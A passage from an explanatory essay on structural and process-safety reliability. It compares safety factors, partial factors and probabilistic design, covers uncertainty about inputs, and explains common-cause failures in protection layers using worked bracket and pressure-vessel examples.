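Elishakoff's formulas show the same effect on the safety factor. Suppose the strength is exactly known, the load has a standard deviation of 5 per cent of its mean, and the engineer will accept one failure in 100,000. If the load is normally distributed, a factor of 1.21 is enough. A load with the same mean and standard deviation but a longer upper tail requires a factor of more than 1.4. Elishakoff's later book, *Safety Factors and Reliability* (2004), treats this sensitivity as a reason to look for safety factors that do not depend on the exact shape of the distribution.

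An engineer can rarely settle the matter with data. A hundred tests might give her a reasonable estimate of the mean and standard deviation, but they would probably include none of the extreme cases that determine a probability of one in a million. The calculation has also so far treated the means and standard deviations as known, although they are estimates.

### Partial factors in building codes

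Most building codes combine the two methods. The engineer works with fixed factors, but there are separate ones for load and strength, and the committee that writes the code chooses them with the help of probability calculations. Teichgräber (2024), in *On the edge of structural code development*, explains that probabilistic methods became popular in the 1960s but seemed too complicated for everyday design. *Partial factors* were the compromise. In their simplest form, the rule that Clausen and Cantwell give is:

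S × γ_S ≤ R / γ_R

The engineer multiplies the load S by one factor and divides the strength R by another, and the design passes if the reduced strength exceeds the increased load. S and R are *characteristic values*, which the code defines. The characteristic strength is usually one that 95 per cent of pieces exceed. With separate factors, the code can require more spare strength for a load that is hard to predict, such as wind, than for the weight of the building. Codes also reduce some loads when several act together, because the strongest wind and the deepest snow seldom coincide.

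Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, gives a relatively simple way to derive partial factors from a target β. Each variable gets a *design value*, which is worse than its mean by a fraction αβV. V is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and α is a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger for variables that contribute more to the overall scatter. The partial factor is the ratio between the design value and the characteristic value.

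Suppose a committee wants β = 3.8 for brackets. It expects V to be 0.15 for the load and 0.1 for the strength, and it sets α to 0.7 for both. The design load is then 1 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 0.15 = 1.40 times the mean load. Vrouwenvelder usually takes the mean as the characteristic load, so the load factor is 1.40. The design strength is 1 − 0.7 × 3.8 × 0.1 = 0.734 times the mean strength, and the characteristic strength is 0.836 times the mean, so the strength factor is 0.836/0.734 = 1.14.

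An engineer using the code needs only those two factors. For a mean load of 100 kilograms, she needs brackets with a characteristic strength of 100 × 1.40 × 1.14 = 160 kilograms, which corresponds to a mean strength of 191 kilograms. Putting this mean strength back into the formula for β gives 3.7, close to the target.

The factors work less well when the scatter differs from what the committee expected. If the load's standard deviation is 25 kilograms instead of 15, the same bracket has a β of 2.9 and fails about once in 500 times. If it is 5, β is 4.6 and the bracket fails about twice in a million. The code would pass both, although the first is almost a thousand times as likely to fail as the second. Teichgräber points out that structures built to such codes meet the target only on average. A code could reduce the differences with more factors for more specific cases, but it would be harder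 to use.

The target of 3.8 is the standard value in the Eurocodes, the European standards for structures. It applies to a working life of 50 years and corresponds to a failure probability a little under one in 10,000. The target is 4.3 where a failure would have severe consequences and 3.3 where the consequences would be smaller.

In theory, the target should also depend on what extra safety costs. Duke University's course notes add the construction cost to the failure probability times the cost of failure, and find the β that minimizes the total. In their example, that β is 2.7. Vrouwenvelder observes that the Eurocode's target does not vary with the cost of making a structure safer. The code also does not make clear whether the target reflects economics or the protection of human life.

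### Tuning the factors to past practice

According to Teichgräber, code writers typically set the target by averaging β over a range of structures that meet the existing rules. They then adjust the new partial factors until new structures have about the same β. The engineers Roësset and Yao, quoted in Elishakoff's book, criticize American codes developed this way. They argue that the committees chose the load and strength factors to reproduce the results of older methods and past experience, when they should have based them on the actual uncertainties.

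If Roësset and Yao are right, a target β expresses in terms of probability how strong buildings already were, so it is not independent evidence that a building is safe. Earlier engineers had often chosen that strength for other reasons. Teichgräber gives the example of reinforcing steel in Britain, which had a safety factor of 2.0 in the early twentieth century. In 1939 the British Standards Institution lowered it to 1.6 for bending and 1.8 for direct tension because the war had made steel scarce. After the war, engineers considered the lower factors reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both.

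Tuning a code to past practice is still reasonable, because buildings that follow the existing rules rarely collapse, and that record is better evidence than a calculation that depends on the tails of uncertain distributions. Companies set many LOPA targets in a similar way. Even a tuned code can improve on a single safety factor, because it can move spare strength from well-understood loads to poorly understood ones while keeping the average the same.

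But the tuning only works while engineers use the methods the code writers had in mind. Many standard models of wind and traffic are designed to overestimate the load, and Teichgräber calls the resulting spare strength *hidden safety*. If an engineer replaces the standard wind model with a more accurate one and keeps the partial factors, the calculated load may fall and she may build a weaker, less safe structure. Teichgräber therefore wants code writers to adjust the factors when engineers adopt better models.

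Partial factors also apply to one beam or column at a time, and the code does not check the whole building. A structure may therefore be safer than its β indicates if other beams can take over from a broken one, or less safe if it collapses when any one beam breaks.

### Whether probabilities should replace factors

Freudenthal, an early advocate of probabilistic design, wanted to go further than partial factors. Elishakoff quotes him as calling it absurd to keep refining stress analysis and then compare the results with a limit that depends on "still more dubious empirical numbers called safety factors". In *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1962), he mainly argues that a structure has no single safety factor, because strength and load both vary and so does their ratio. One bracket may hold 140 kilograms and meet a load of 110, a ratio of 1.27, while the next holds 160 and meets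 a load of 90, a ratio of 1.78. The 1.5 describes only the middle of this distribution. An engineer cares about the chance that the ratio is below 1, and Freudenthal argues that this probability should replace the factor or at least be the only rational measure of safety.

He adds that a failure probability has to refer to a period of time. A shelf in use for fifty years will probably carry a heavier load at some point than one in use for five, so its bracket is more likely to fail. The safety factor does not reflect this unless the engineer changes the load she enters.

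The three brackets with a factor of 1.5 support Freudenthal's argument. Anyone who judged the brackets equally safe despite knowing their standard deviations would be ignoring useful information. It is less clear that engineers should therefore design by calculating failure probabilities.

Clausen and Cantwell distinguish between a *criterion of rightness*, which determines whether a decision was correct, and a *decision method*, which is a way of reaching one. Their example is the rule that a driver should stay three seconds behind the car in front. The rule reflects reaction times, brakes and the value of arriving quickly, but the driver only has to count to three. If she tried to calculate the probability of a crash, she would watch the road less closely. They see safety factors as decision methods too. So even if Freudenthal is right that probability is the proper measure of safety, an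 engineer could still do better by following a safety factor, especially if she lacks the data or time to calculate the probability well.

This defence works only for a good rule, and it can be hard to tell whether a rule is good. Clausen and Cantwell note that people have adjusted many factors in response to events and new research, and that some of the reasons are now lost. An old factor may reflect experience that is missing from recent data sets, or it may be a historical accident. Clausen and Cantwell do not know how good the statistics would have to be before engineers should overrule such a factor, and they consider it provisional to say that any factor makes something safe enough.

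Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both safety factors and probability calculations. They consider the calculations particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of a safety measure. But in most applications the uncertainties are too large for a calculation to give an objective probability of failure. They call safety factors indispensable for dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate.

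An exercise in Duke University's notes shows how β can help set priorities. The bracket with standard deviations of 15 and 15 has a β of 2.36. If the average load rose by 10 per cent and its standard deviation by 20 per cent, a manager might propose restoring the old β by making the brackets more uniform. But even if every bracket held exactly 150 kilograms, β would be only 40/18 = 2.2, so the company has to make the brackets stronger or control the load. Moderate errors in the inputs would not change that conclusion, but they would change the failure probability a great deal. Bridges and colleagues similarly advised engineers using LOPA to trust comparisons more than frequencies.

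Vrouwenvelder agrees that the calculations leave out important dangers that have no meaningful probability, even though he works on the methods himself. He lists design errors, construction errors, misuse and poor maintenance among the foreseeable hazards, but says that engineers are still far from meaningfully connecting structural calculations to models of human error. Engineers rely on quality checks to catch such mistakes. He thinks completely unknown hazards are rare, and worries more about the ones that people forget, neglect or underestimate. He recommends *robustness* for those, which means designing a structure so that damage to one part does not bring down the rest, whatever the cause.

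As Freudenthal might answer, a safety factor does not measure the protection against unlisted dangers either. An engineer who lowers it from 1.5 to 1.4 cannot say how many of those dangers it no longer covers. But a designer who removes all the strength that is unnecessary according to the calculation assumes that the calculation includes every danger. Doorn and Hansson's position seems more reasonable for most structures, though Freudenthal's is stronger for mass-produced parts with long records and well-measured loads.

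### The truss and the wing

Supporters of probabilistic design also argue that it saves material. In *Comparison of the reliability-based and safety factor methods for structural design*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) designed a two-bar truss and a supersonic wing by both methods. They found that the reliability-based design was no heavier than the safety-factor design "under the same reliability requirements".

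This result is almost guaranteed, because the reliability-based method searches for the lightest design that meets a required reliability. If the safety-factor design also meets it, the search could have chosen that design, so a successful search cannot end with a heavier one. The comparison also uses calculated reliability for both designs, so it depends on the calculation describing the uncertainties correctly.

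Suppose a shelf fails if either of its two brackets fails, the brackets fail independently, and all loads and strengths are normally distributed. Each bracket has a mean load of 100 kilograms. The standard deviations of load and strength are both 10 kilograms for the first bracket, and 20 and 25 kilograms respectively for the second. A safety factor of 1.5 gives each bracket a mean strength of 150 kilograms. The shelf then has a 5.9 per cent probability of failure, almost always because of the second bracket.

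An engineer who knows the standard deviations can move strength to where it is needed. If she gives the first bracket a strength of 140 kilograms and the second 155, the total strength is 5 kilograms lower, and the shelf fails only 4.5 per cent of the time.

If she was wrong about the first bracket and both of its standard deviations are really 15, her lighter shelf has a 7.1 per cent chance of failing. The shelf with a factor of 1.5 on both brackets would have a 6.8 per cent chance.

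## Including uncertainty about the inputs

The engineer's calculation for the lighter shelf could not have revealed the extra scatter in the first bracket, because she treated every mean and standard deviation as exact. She can treat those inputs as uncertain too, but then she has to decide how uncertain they are.

### Calculating in two levels

The usual method is a two-level calculation. At the outer level, the engineer randomly draws a possible value for each uncertain input, such as the average strength of the brackets. At the inner level, she calculates the failure probability as if those values were correct. She repeats both steps thousands of times, then reports the mean and spread of the failure probabilities. Engineers call this repeated random drawing a *Monte Carlo* calculation.

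Sometimes a formula can replace the drawing. Suppose the engineer is unsure of a bracket's reliability index β, and her uncertainty follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. For any given β, the failure probability Φ(−β) is the chance that a normal variable Z, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is greater than β. So the mean failure probability is the chance that Z − β is above zero. That difference is also normal, with mean −m and variance 1 + s², which gives:

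mean failure probability = Φ(−m / √(1 + s²))

If β is exactly 3, the failure probability is 0.00135. If β has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the mean failure probability is Φ(−2.12) = 0.017, more than twelve times as high.

The mean rises even though the engineer is as likely to have underestimated β as to have overestimated it, because an overestimate has a much larger effect on the failure probability. If β is actually 4, the failure probability falls from 0.00135 to 0.00003, a reduction of about 0.001, but if β is actually 2, it rises to 0.023, an increase of about 0.02. There is a 90 per cent chance that β lies between about 1.4 and 4.6, which corresponds to failure probabilities from about 9 in 100 to 2 in a million.

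For a single bracket, error and variability have the same effect on the mean failure probability. Suppose the mean load is 100 kilograms and the mean strength is 150, each with a standard deviation of 10. If the calculated mean strength may itself be wrong, with a standard deviation of 10, the engineer adds a third variance. The effective β falls from 3.54 to 50/√300 = 2.89, and the failure probability rises from 2 in 10,000 to 2 in 1,000. The result would be the same if the extra uncertainty came from scatter between brackets. With two layers, however, it matters a great deal whether the uncertainty is error or variability.

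### Layers that share an unknown

Suppose the analyst of the steel vessel took the credits for the automatic shutdown and the relief valve from the same industry records, and suspects that they come from better-maintained sites than hers. She thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the records apply to her site, in which case each layer has *p* = 0.001. If they don't, each has *p* = 0.091. The mean for each layer is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.01, the same credit as before.

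But both layers have to fail for the vessel to burst, so the analyst needs the mean of *p*², which is larger than the square of the mean:

mean of p² = (mean of p)² + variance of p = 0.0001 + 0.000729 = 0.000829

With a control failure every ten years and an alarm that fails one time in ten, the vessel bursts 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.000829 = 0.0000083 times a year, or 8.3 times per million years. The analyst got 1 per million years by multiplying the two credits. The vessel still meets the target of 10 per million years, but almost all of the spare protection has gone.

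Nothing physical connects the two layers in this example. Once *p* is fixed, a failed shutdown does not make the relief valve more likely to fail, but it is evidence about the value of *p*. Shutdown failures are so much more common if *p* is 0.091 that, after seeing one, the analyst should be 91 per cent sure that the records do not apply. Her estimate of the relief valve's failure probability then rises from 0.01 to 0.083.

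The effect grows with the number of layers. If three layers shared this unknown *p*, the chance that all three fail would be 75 times what the product rule gives. The same effect arises with the uncertain β of the previous example. Two layers that share a β of 3, give or take 1, fail together about 27 times in 10,000, whereas the product rule gives 0.017 × 0.017, or about 3 in 10,000.

The mean of 8.3 in a million is an average of two possible frequencies, neither of which is close to it. If the records apply, the vessel bursts once in 100 million years, and if they don't, it bursts once in 12,000 years. The analyst should report this spread as well as the mean, because a manager may want to know that there is a 10 per cent chance that the frequency is eight times the target.

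Replacing each input with a short list of values and their probabilities is an established method. Kaplan described it in *On the method of discrete probability distributions in risk and reliability calculations* (1981) and applied it to earthquake risk. In the same year, he and George Apostolakis warned about shared unknowns in *Pitfalls in risk calculations*.

*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) uses the term *state-of-knowledge correlation* for the correlation that arises when engineers estimate the failure rates of identical or similar components from the same data. ("PRA" stands for probabilistic risk assessment.) An analyst who ignores this correlation underestimates both the mean risk and the uncertainty about it.

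A Monte Carlo calculation accounts for the shared error if the analyst draws one value of *p* and uses it for every component in the group. Drawing a separate value for each component removes the shared error from the result, because a high value for one will usually coincide with a low value for another.

Drouin and colleagues also warn that analysts can wrongly discard combinations of failures before they study the uncertainty. A reactor model contains so many combinations that analysts drop those below a cut-off frequency. If the cut-off were 5 in a million, an analyst who multiplied the vessel's credits would get 1 in a million for the burst and discard it, although its mean frequency is 8.3 in a million.

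Under the guidance, an analyst may simply calculate with the mean of each input when the correlation does not matter, and a single best estimate is enough for the least demanding grade of assessment. But Drouin and colleagues point out that showing the correlation is unimportant can take as much effort as including it. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, also covers the correlation in its companion guidelines. It prefers a full Monte Carlo calculation and, where that is impractical, suggests a comparison with a similar plant whose analysts have already done one.

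The same arithmetic shows how precise a LOPA result can be. Suppose the credits of 0.01 for the vessel's shutdown and relief valve are each uncertain by a factor of ten, as in the example from Bridges and colleagues, and that this is a 90 per cent range on a lognormal distribution. If the two errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the burst frequency is uncertain by a factor of about 26. If the layers share one error, it is uncertain by a factor of 100. Stating results to within a factor of ten, as Bridges and colleagues recommend, is therefore too precise in both cases, even if the other two inputs are known exactly.

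The analyst also has to decide whether a credit is a median or a mean. In this example the median is 0.01, and the mean is 0.027 because the distribution has a long upper tail. Using means instead of medians raises the burst frequency from 1 to 7 in a million, even if the errors are independent.

A two-level calculation includes only the uncertainty that the analyst enters. Drouin and colleagues separate uncertainty about parameters, such as *p*, from uncertainty about whether the model is right and whether it is complete. Drawing thousands of values of *p* for the relief valve does not account for the chance that someone closes the block valve beside it. Uncertainty about parameters is also larger for new reactor designs, which have no operating history. Analysts can borrow data from other industries and ask experts to adjust them, but the resulting distribution depends heavily on judgement.

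### What tests without a failure can prove

The analyst could test the layers instead of relying on someone else's records. If a layer fails with probability *p* and each test is independent, the chance of *n* tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose all *n* tests succeed. The analyst can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, any *p* for which this result had less than a 5 per cent chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for a small *p* gives:

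p ≤ about 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Thirty successful tests show only that *p* is below about 3/30, or 0.1, and lowering that bound tenfold takes ten times as many tests.

| Highest *p* consistent with the tests | Tests needed, all successful | Time at one test a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 2.4 years |
| 0.01 | 299 | 25 years |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 250 years |
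| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 2,500 years |

A single failure raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a site would need roughly 470 tests instead of 299 to show that *p* is below 0.01.

The vessel's original credits imply that the shutdown and the relief valve fail together once in 10,000 demands. The site would need nearly 30,000 tests of the pair to prove this. It could instead test each layer 299 times, show that each *p* is below 0.01, and multiply the two bounds. Both bounds hold with at least 90 per cent confidence, and if they do, the product cannot exceed 0.0001, whether or not the analyst's errors about the layers are related. But multiplying the bounds assumes that the layers fail independently once each *p* is fixed, and separate tests cannot show that.

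The bound is pessimistic because it ignores everything the analyst knew before the tests. After ten successful tests of a common type of relief valve, the bound is 0.26, although nobody familiar with such valves would expect them to fail that often. Combining tests with earlier knowledge requires Bayesian revision, which a later section covers. The bound can also be too optimistic, because it applies only to demands like those in the tests. A valve that opens 299 times in clean gas on a workshop bench may stick after a winter outdoors.

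### Bounds instead of distributions

An analyst who does not know *p* may not know how to spread probability over its possible values either. If she knows only that the shutdown and the relief valve share a *p* somewhere between 0.001 and 0.1, she might treat every value in that range as equally likely, as Acar and colleagues did with their errors. The vessel's mean frequency is then 34 bursts in a million years, more than three times the target. But she could instead spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that *p* is as likely to lie between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1. The mean is then 11 in a million, only just above the target. Both distributions look like neutral ways to express ignorance, but she might conclude from the first that the vessel needs another layer and from the second that it is nearly good enough.

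Beer, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Structural Reliability Assessment with Fuzzy Probabilities*, object to such choices, arguing that even a uniform distribution adds information that the bounds do not contain. The starting assumption soon loses its influence if there are plenty of data, but it may dominate the result if data are scarce. In such cases, they recommend that engineers look for the worst plausible model instead of averaging over all plausible models with arbitrary weights.

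The simplest way to include this uncertainty is to calculate with intervals. For the vessel, the analyst enters 0.001 for both layers and then 0.1 for both, and gets a range from one burst in 100 million years to one in 10,000 years. Methods that work with a set of probability models in this way are called *imprecise probability*. The analyst can still describe variability with a distribution, but gives its mean or standard deviation as an interval, so the failure probability is also an interval.

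Beer and colleagues demonstrate this on a concrete frame whose vertical loads increase until it fails. The load is random, and the engineer does not know its mean or standard deviation exactly, or how stiffly the soil holds the column bases. The required β is 3.8.

| Input or result | Best estimate | Full range | Narrower range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean load factor | 5.9 | 5.7 to 6.0 | 5.78 to 5.96 |
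| Standard deviation of load factor | 0.11 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.092 to 0.116 |
| Stiffness of column bases (MNm/rad) | 9 | 5 to 13 | 6.6 to 11.4 |
| Reliability index β | 5.2 | 2.5 to 7.6 | 3.9 to 6.6 |

The frame passes easily with the best estimates. Over the full range of inputs, however, β could be as low as 2.5, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 6 in 1,000. The engineer might then reject the design, but she could accept it if further investigation narrowed the inputs to the ranges in the last column. Beer and colleagues chose the inputs for this artificial example to demonstrate the method.

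A common objection to intervals is that an engineer who cannot give an exact value for the soil stiffness must instead give exact values for its lowest and highest possible levels, which may be harder. If she sets these bounds cautiously, the resulting range may be too wide to help with any decision, like the vessel's range of one in 100 million to one in 10,000.

Beer and colleagues accept the first part of this objection and respond with *fuzzy sets*, which are series of nested intervals. The full and narrower ranges in the table are two members of such a series. The engineer no longer has to commit to one pair of bounds, and she can see how quickly the result worsens as the intervals widen, but she still has to choose the series. Each interval has a level between 0 and 1. Beer and colleagues say these levels have no specific meaning and only organise the calculation. They think reading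 the levels as degrees of possibility may help with ranking, but should not be the basis for critical decisions.

### How wrong the inputs can be

Ben-Haim (1994), in *A Non-Probabilistic Concept of Reliability*, asks how far reality can depart from the engineer's assumptions before a design could fail, rather than how likely the design is to fail. He applies this approach to thin-walled shells under a load along their axis. Such shells buckle more easily if they deviate from their intended shape, and the designer may know only the largest deviation that the factory allows.

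Suppose a perfect shell buckles at 100 tonnes, and each millimetre of allowed deviation lowers the strength of the worst possible shell by 8 tonnes. If the shell has to carry 60 tonnes, the factory can allow deviations of just under 5 millimetres. The designer does not need to know how often each shape occurs, because every shell within the tolerance is strong enough.

The same reasoning works for the bracket with an expected load of 100 kilograms and an expected strength of 150. If the load may be higher than expected and the strength lower by the same percentage, the bracket holds until that percentage reaches 20, when both are 120 kilograms. For the vessel, the shared *p* of the shutdown and the relief valve could rise from 0.01 to 0.032 before the vessel missed its target. If all four inputs were too optimistic by the same factor, a factor of only 1.8 would make the vessel miss its target.

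Ben-Haim prefers sets to probabilities partly because engineers fit distributions to ordinary events, while failure depends on rare ones. His example is a tube under uncertain internal pressure, designed to have a one-in-a-million chance of bursting. He calculates that an almost undetectable error in the pressure distribution would make a burst ten times as likely.

That calculation contains a mistake. His formula holds only if the tube bursts at or below 4 times the average pressure, where the error begins, but a tube designed for one failure in a million bursts at nearly 14 times the average. The error he describes raises the probability of any pressure by at most a tenth of a per cent, so it cannot raise the probability of a burst by more than that.

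His general point is still correct, as a simpler example shows. Suppose that 9 times in a million a regulator sticks and drives the pressure far above normal, and the engineer has left this out of her distribution. The tube then bursts 10 times in a million instead of once. By the 3/n rule, she would need more than 300,000 observations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the regulator stick at least once.

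The main weakness of the set-based method is that it gives no likelihoods. A bracket that tolerates errors of 20 per cent may be very safe if engineers usually predict such loads to within 5 per cent, and unsafe if they are often wrong by 30 per cent. Ben-Haim accepts this limitation. Where the information does not support a judgement of likelihood, he writes, making one "would be deceptive and could be dangerous". But a regulator with a target failure frequency cannot tell from the 20 per cent figure whether the bracket meets it.

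He also concedes that choosing a set involves assumptions beyond the data. In the bracket example, we assumed that the load and the strength could be wrong by the same percentage. If we knew the strength exactly, the bracket would tolerate a 50 per cent error in the load. The method also measures errors from the engineer's best estimates, so it is of little use if she has no good estimate.

### Designing from a few measurements

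Engineers often have some measurements of an input, but too few to determine its distribution. *Conservative reliability-based design optimization method with insufficient input data* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2016) describes a method in which the engineer sets both the highest acceptable failure probability and how confident she wants to be, given her limited data, that the design meets it.

Their method is a two-level calculation that gives a confidence instead of a mean. The computer uses the measurements to draw a possible mean and variance for each input, and also draws a possible shape for the input's distribution. It calculates the failure probability for each draw, and the share of draws that meet the target is the confidence. If this is lower than the engineer wants, say 90 per cent, the program changes the design and tries again.

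Cho and colleagues tested this on a mathematical design problem with two uncertain inputs, whose true distributions they knew, so they could check the results. The target failure probability was 2.275 per cent. One design met it, with true failure probabilities of 1.8 and 1.5 per cent for the two main ways it could fail. With only 10 pairs of measurements, the confidence that the design met the target was 24 per cent for one type of failure and 41 per cent for the other. With 100 pairs, both figures were still only about 60 per cent.

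Reaching 90 per cent confidence from 10 pairs required a much safer design. Its true failure probabilities were 0.05 and 0.02 per cent, far below what the target allowed, and it cost 12 per cent more than the best design possible with full knowledge. With 20 pairs the extra cost was 8 per cent. The cost scale is artificial, but it illustrates the obvious objection to conservative design, that the customer may pay for a lot of unnecessary strength. Cho and colleagues regard some of this as inevitable when data are scarce. When they compared their method with an older one that simply enlarges the measured variance, the older one produced even more expensive designs.

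They then repeated the procedure 1,000 times, with a different sample of 20 pairs each time. About 95 per cent of the designs met the target for each of the two ways of failing. The average failure probability was below 1 per cent, but the worst design's was 6.8 per cent, three times the target. Most of the designs were stronger than necessary, but a misleading sample could still produce an unsafe one.

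Ignoring the uncertainty can produce a design that fails more often than intended. In a second problem, based on a car's protection in a side impact, Cho and colleagues first used a conventional method that treats the measured scatter as exact. With 30 to 60 measurements of each input and a target failure probability of 10 per cent, the design had a probability of nearly 14 per cent for two of its requirements. Another design, based on 10 to 20 measurements of each input, came closer to the target, but only because that sample happened to be more favourable.

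The conservative method treats seven families of distributions as equally plausible at the start, so it may give false confidence if the true distribution belongs to none of them. It also assumes that future loads and materials will resemble those in the sample.

### How much stronger to build

Beck, Gomes and Bazan (2012), in *On the Robustness of Structural Risk Optimization with Respect to Epistemic Uncertainties*, estimate how much extra strength is worth buying when the calculated failure probability may itself be wrong. The study is purely numerical. In their model, construction cost rises in proportion to the safety factor, and a failure costs 10 times as much as construction. The best safety factor minimises the sum of construction cost and expected failure cost.

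If load and strength both have a standard deviation of 10 per cent of their means, the best factor is 1.44, and the calculated failure probability is about 6 in 1,000. Beck and colleagues then suppose that this probability could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and the scatter and the cost of failure by 20 per cent each. They add a penalty for the range of costs that these errors could produce, giving less weight to the more extreme errors. The best factor rises to 1.67, which lowers the calculated failure probability to about 3 in 10,000.

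Underestimating the failure probability tenfold changes the expected cost of failure much more than overestimating it tenfold. If a structure with a factor of 1 costs 1 unit, the expected cost of failure at a factor of 1.44 is about 0.09 units. That expected cost falls by 0.08 units if the true failure probability is ten times lower than calculated, and rises by 0.78 units if it is ten times higher.

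The change is much larger if the scatter is larger. With standard deviations of 30 per cent, the best factor rises from 2.31 to 3.85. In this model a stronger structure also has more scatter in its strength, so each additional unit of strength adds less safety. Increasing the factor by two thirds lowers the calculated failure probability only from about 4 per cent to just under 1 per cent.

These results depend on the expert who decides how large the errors might be. Beck and colleagues repeated the calculation for a steel beam with an optimistic, a neutral and a pessimistic expert, and the pessimist recommended the strongest beam. The penalty also covers the whole range of possible costs, including those lower than expected, so an engineer who cared only about average cost would choose differently.

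For the steel beam, Beck and colleagues express the answer as a multiple of the strength that American codes already require. With the neutral expert and a failure that costs 5 times as much as construction, the best multiple rises from 0.82 to 0.93 when they include the errors. With a failure that costs 20 times as much, it rises from 0.95 to 1.07. Both higher values are close to 1, the strength in the existing codes. Beck and colleagues suggest that this may be because code writers have allowed for such errors over the years without calculating them.

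## Allowing for layers that fail together

When the vessel's analyst was unsure how reliable the shutdown and the relief valve were, her estimate rose from 1 to 8.3 bursts in a million years. In that example, only her uncertainty connected the two layers. On a real site, something else usually connects them too, so they fail together more often than the product rule predicts, even if the analyst knows each *p* exactly.

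### Why layers fail together

In *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand separates the *root cause*, which is why one component failed, from the *coupling factor*, which is why others failed too. Suppose a technician adjusts the vessel's pressure sensors using a manual that contains a wrong figure. The wrong figure is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that he used the same manual for every sensor. Rausand advises engineers to find coupling factors by looking for what components share, such as location, design, software, procedures or maintenance staff.

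The most obvious similarity between layers is a shared part. In one of Rausand's examples, two pressure sensors connect to the equipment through the same opening. If solids plug the opening, neither sensor can detect a rise in pressure.

Layers with no part in common may still share an environment, as at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in 2011. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), the reactors shut down after the earthquake and cooling began. But the earthquake had cut all six power lines to the site, and the tsunami then disabled all but one of the emergency alternating-current supplies. The tsunami also left the plant with nowhere to discharge its heat, and eventually the instruments failed. All six power lines were exposed to the same earthquake. If each had instead been out of service one day in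 100, independently of the others, all six would have been out on the same day only once in a trillion days on average.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency attributes some of the losses to the plant's layout and the lack of reliable flood defences. It still supports defence in depth, but wants regulators to check that a single external event cannot defeat several levels of protection.

Engineers may know that layers share a hazard but not how strongly it links them. Budnitz, Hardy and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation of Seismic Performance in Similar SSCs (Structures, Systems, and Components)*, found that analysts of earthquake risk usually choose one of two extremes. They assume that identical components side by side always fail together, and that different components, or similar ones in different parts of the plant, fail independently. If each of two pumps has a 30 per cent chance of failing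 in a certain earthquake, the chance of losing both is 30 per cent if they always fail together and 9 per cent if they fail independently. The paper recommends separating the sources of variation that both components share, such as the strength of the shaking, from those that affect each one alone.

Shared maintenance or design can make layers fail together even when they are far apart. A technician with a faulty manual may make the same mistake in two buildings, and two valves of the same model may have the same weak spring.

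Layers can also fail together because some demands are hard for all of them. For example, the vessel's pressure might rise so fast that the shutdown reacts too late and the relief valve cannot release enough gas. This could happen even if both layers were in perfect condition and had nothing in common.

### A shared part in a fault tree

If the analyst can identify a shared part, she can calculate its effect exactly with a fault tree. Suppose the vessel's alarm and automatic shutdown share a pressure sensor, separate from the control system's, that misses high pressure 5 times in 1,000. The rest of the alarm, including the operator, fails 95 times in 1,000, and the rest of the shutdown 5 times in 1,000. The alarm's *p* is then about 0.1 and the shutdown's about 0.01, as before. The product rule gives 0.001 for the chance that both fail.

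In the fault tree, the sensor's failure is a single event that disables both layers. Both fail if the sensor fails, or if the sensor works and the rest of each layer fails:

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.095 × 0.005 = 0.0055

The vessel therefore bursts 5.5 times in a million years instead of once. The simple LOPA remedy of giving the alarm no credit would put the figure at 10.

Jin and Summers (2016), in *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis*, make the same argument using the example of a long-distance gas pipeline. They consider it too optimistic to treat partly dependent layers as independent, and too pessimistic to ignore the protection those layers still provide. They therefore combine the layers' fault trees with an *event tree*, a diagram of what can happen after the initiating event.

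The calculation is exact only for the shared causes included in the tree. Rausand recommends a separate entry for each known cause, such as a power failure, human error or storm. The others are usually too numerous to list, so the analyst combines them into one event and estimates how often it occurs.

### The common-cause fraction

That estimate is usually based on the *common-cause fraction*, *c*, which is the share of a layer's failures that also disable its partner. Engineers call this fraction the beta factor, and Rausand describes the beta-factor model as the most widely used model for common causes.

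Suppose *c* is 0.1 for the vessel's shutdown and relief valve, each of which has *p* = 0.01. In a million demands, each layer fails 10,000 times. On 1,000 of those occasions a common cause disables both. The other 9,000 failures of each layer are independent, so they coincide about 0.009 × 0.009 × 1,000,000 = 81 times. Both layers therefore fail about 1,081 times in a million demands, whereas the product rule gives 100. In general, for two layers with the same *p*:

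P(both fail) ≈ cp + ((1 − c)p)²

The control system still fails once in ten years and the alarm one time in ten, so the burst frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001081 a year, or 10.8 in a million years. That is now above the vessel's target of 10. The target would be met only if *c* were below about 0.092.

Uncertainty about *p* raises the chance that both layers fail. If there is again a 10 per cent chance that the industry records do not apply to the site, the mean of *p*² is 0.000829. With *c* still at 0.1, the chance that both layers fail is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.81 × 0.000829 = 0.00167. The vessel then bursts about 17 times in a million years.

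A manager might respond by adding a third layer with the same *p*. If the common cause disables that layer too, it hardly helps:

| *c* | Bursts per million years, shutdown and relief valve | Bursts per million years, with a third layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 10.8 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

With *c* = 0, the third layer makes bursts a hundred times rarer. With *c* = 0.1, it prevents only the rare accidents in which the shutdown and the relief valve fail separately. The common cause alone produces 10 bursts in a million years, so adding more such layers would never bring the rate below the target.

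The model can underestimate how much a third layer helps, because in it every failure affects either one layer or all of them. A real fire might destroy two layers and leave the third intact. Rausand describes other models that allow for this, but they need more parameters.

### The smallest *p* as a limit

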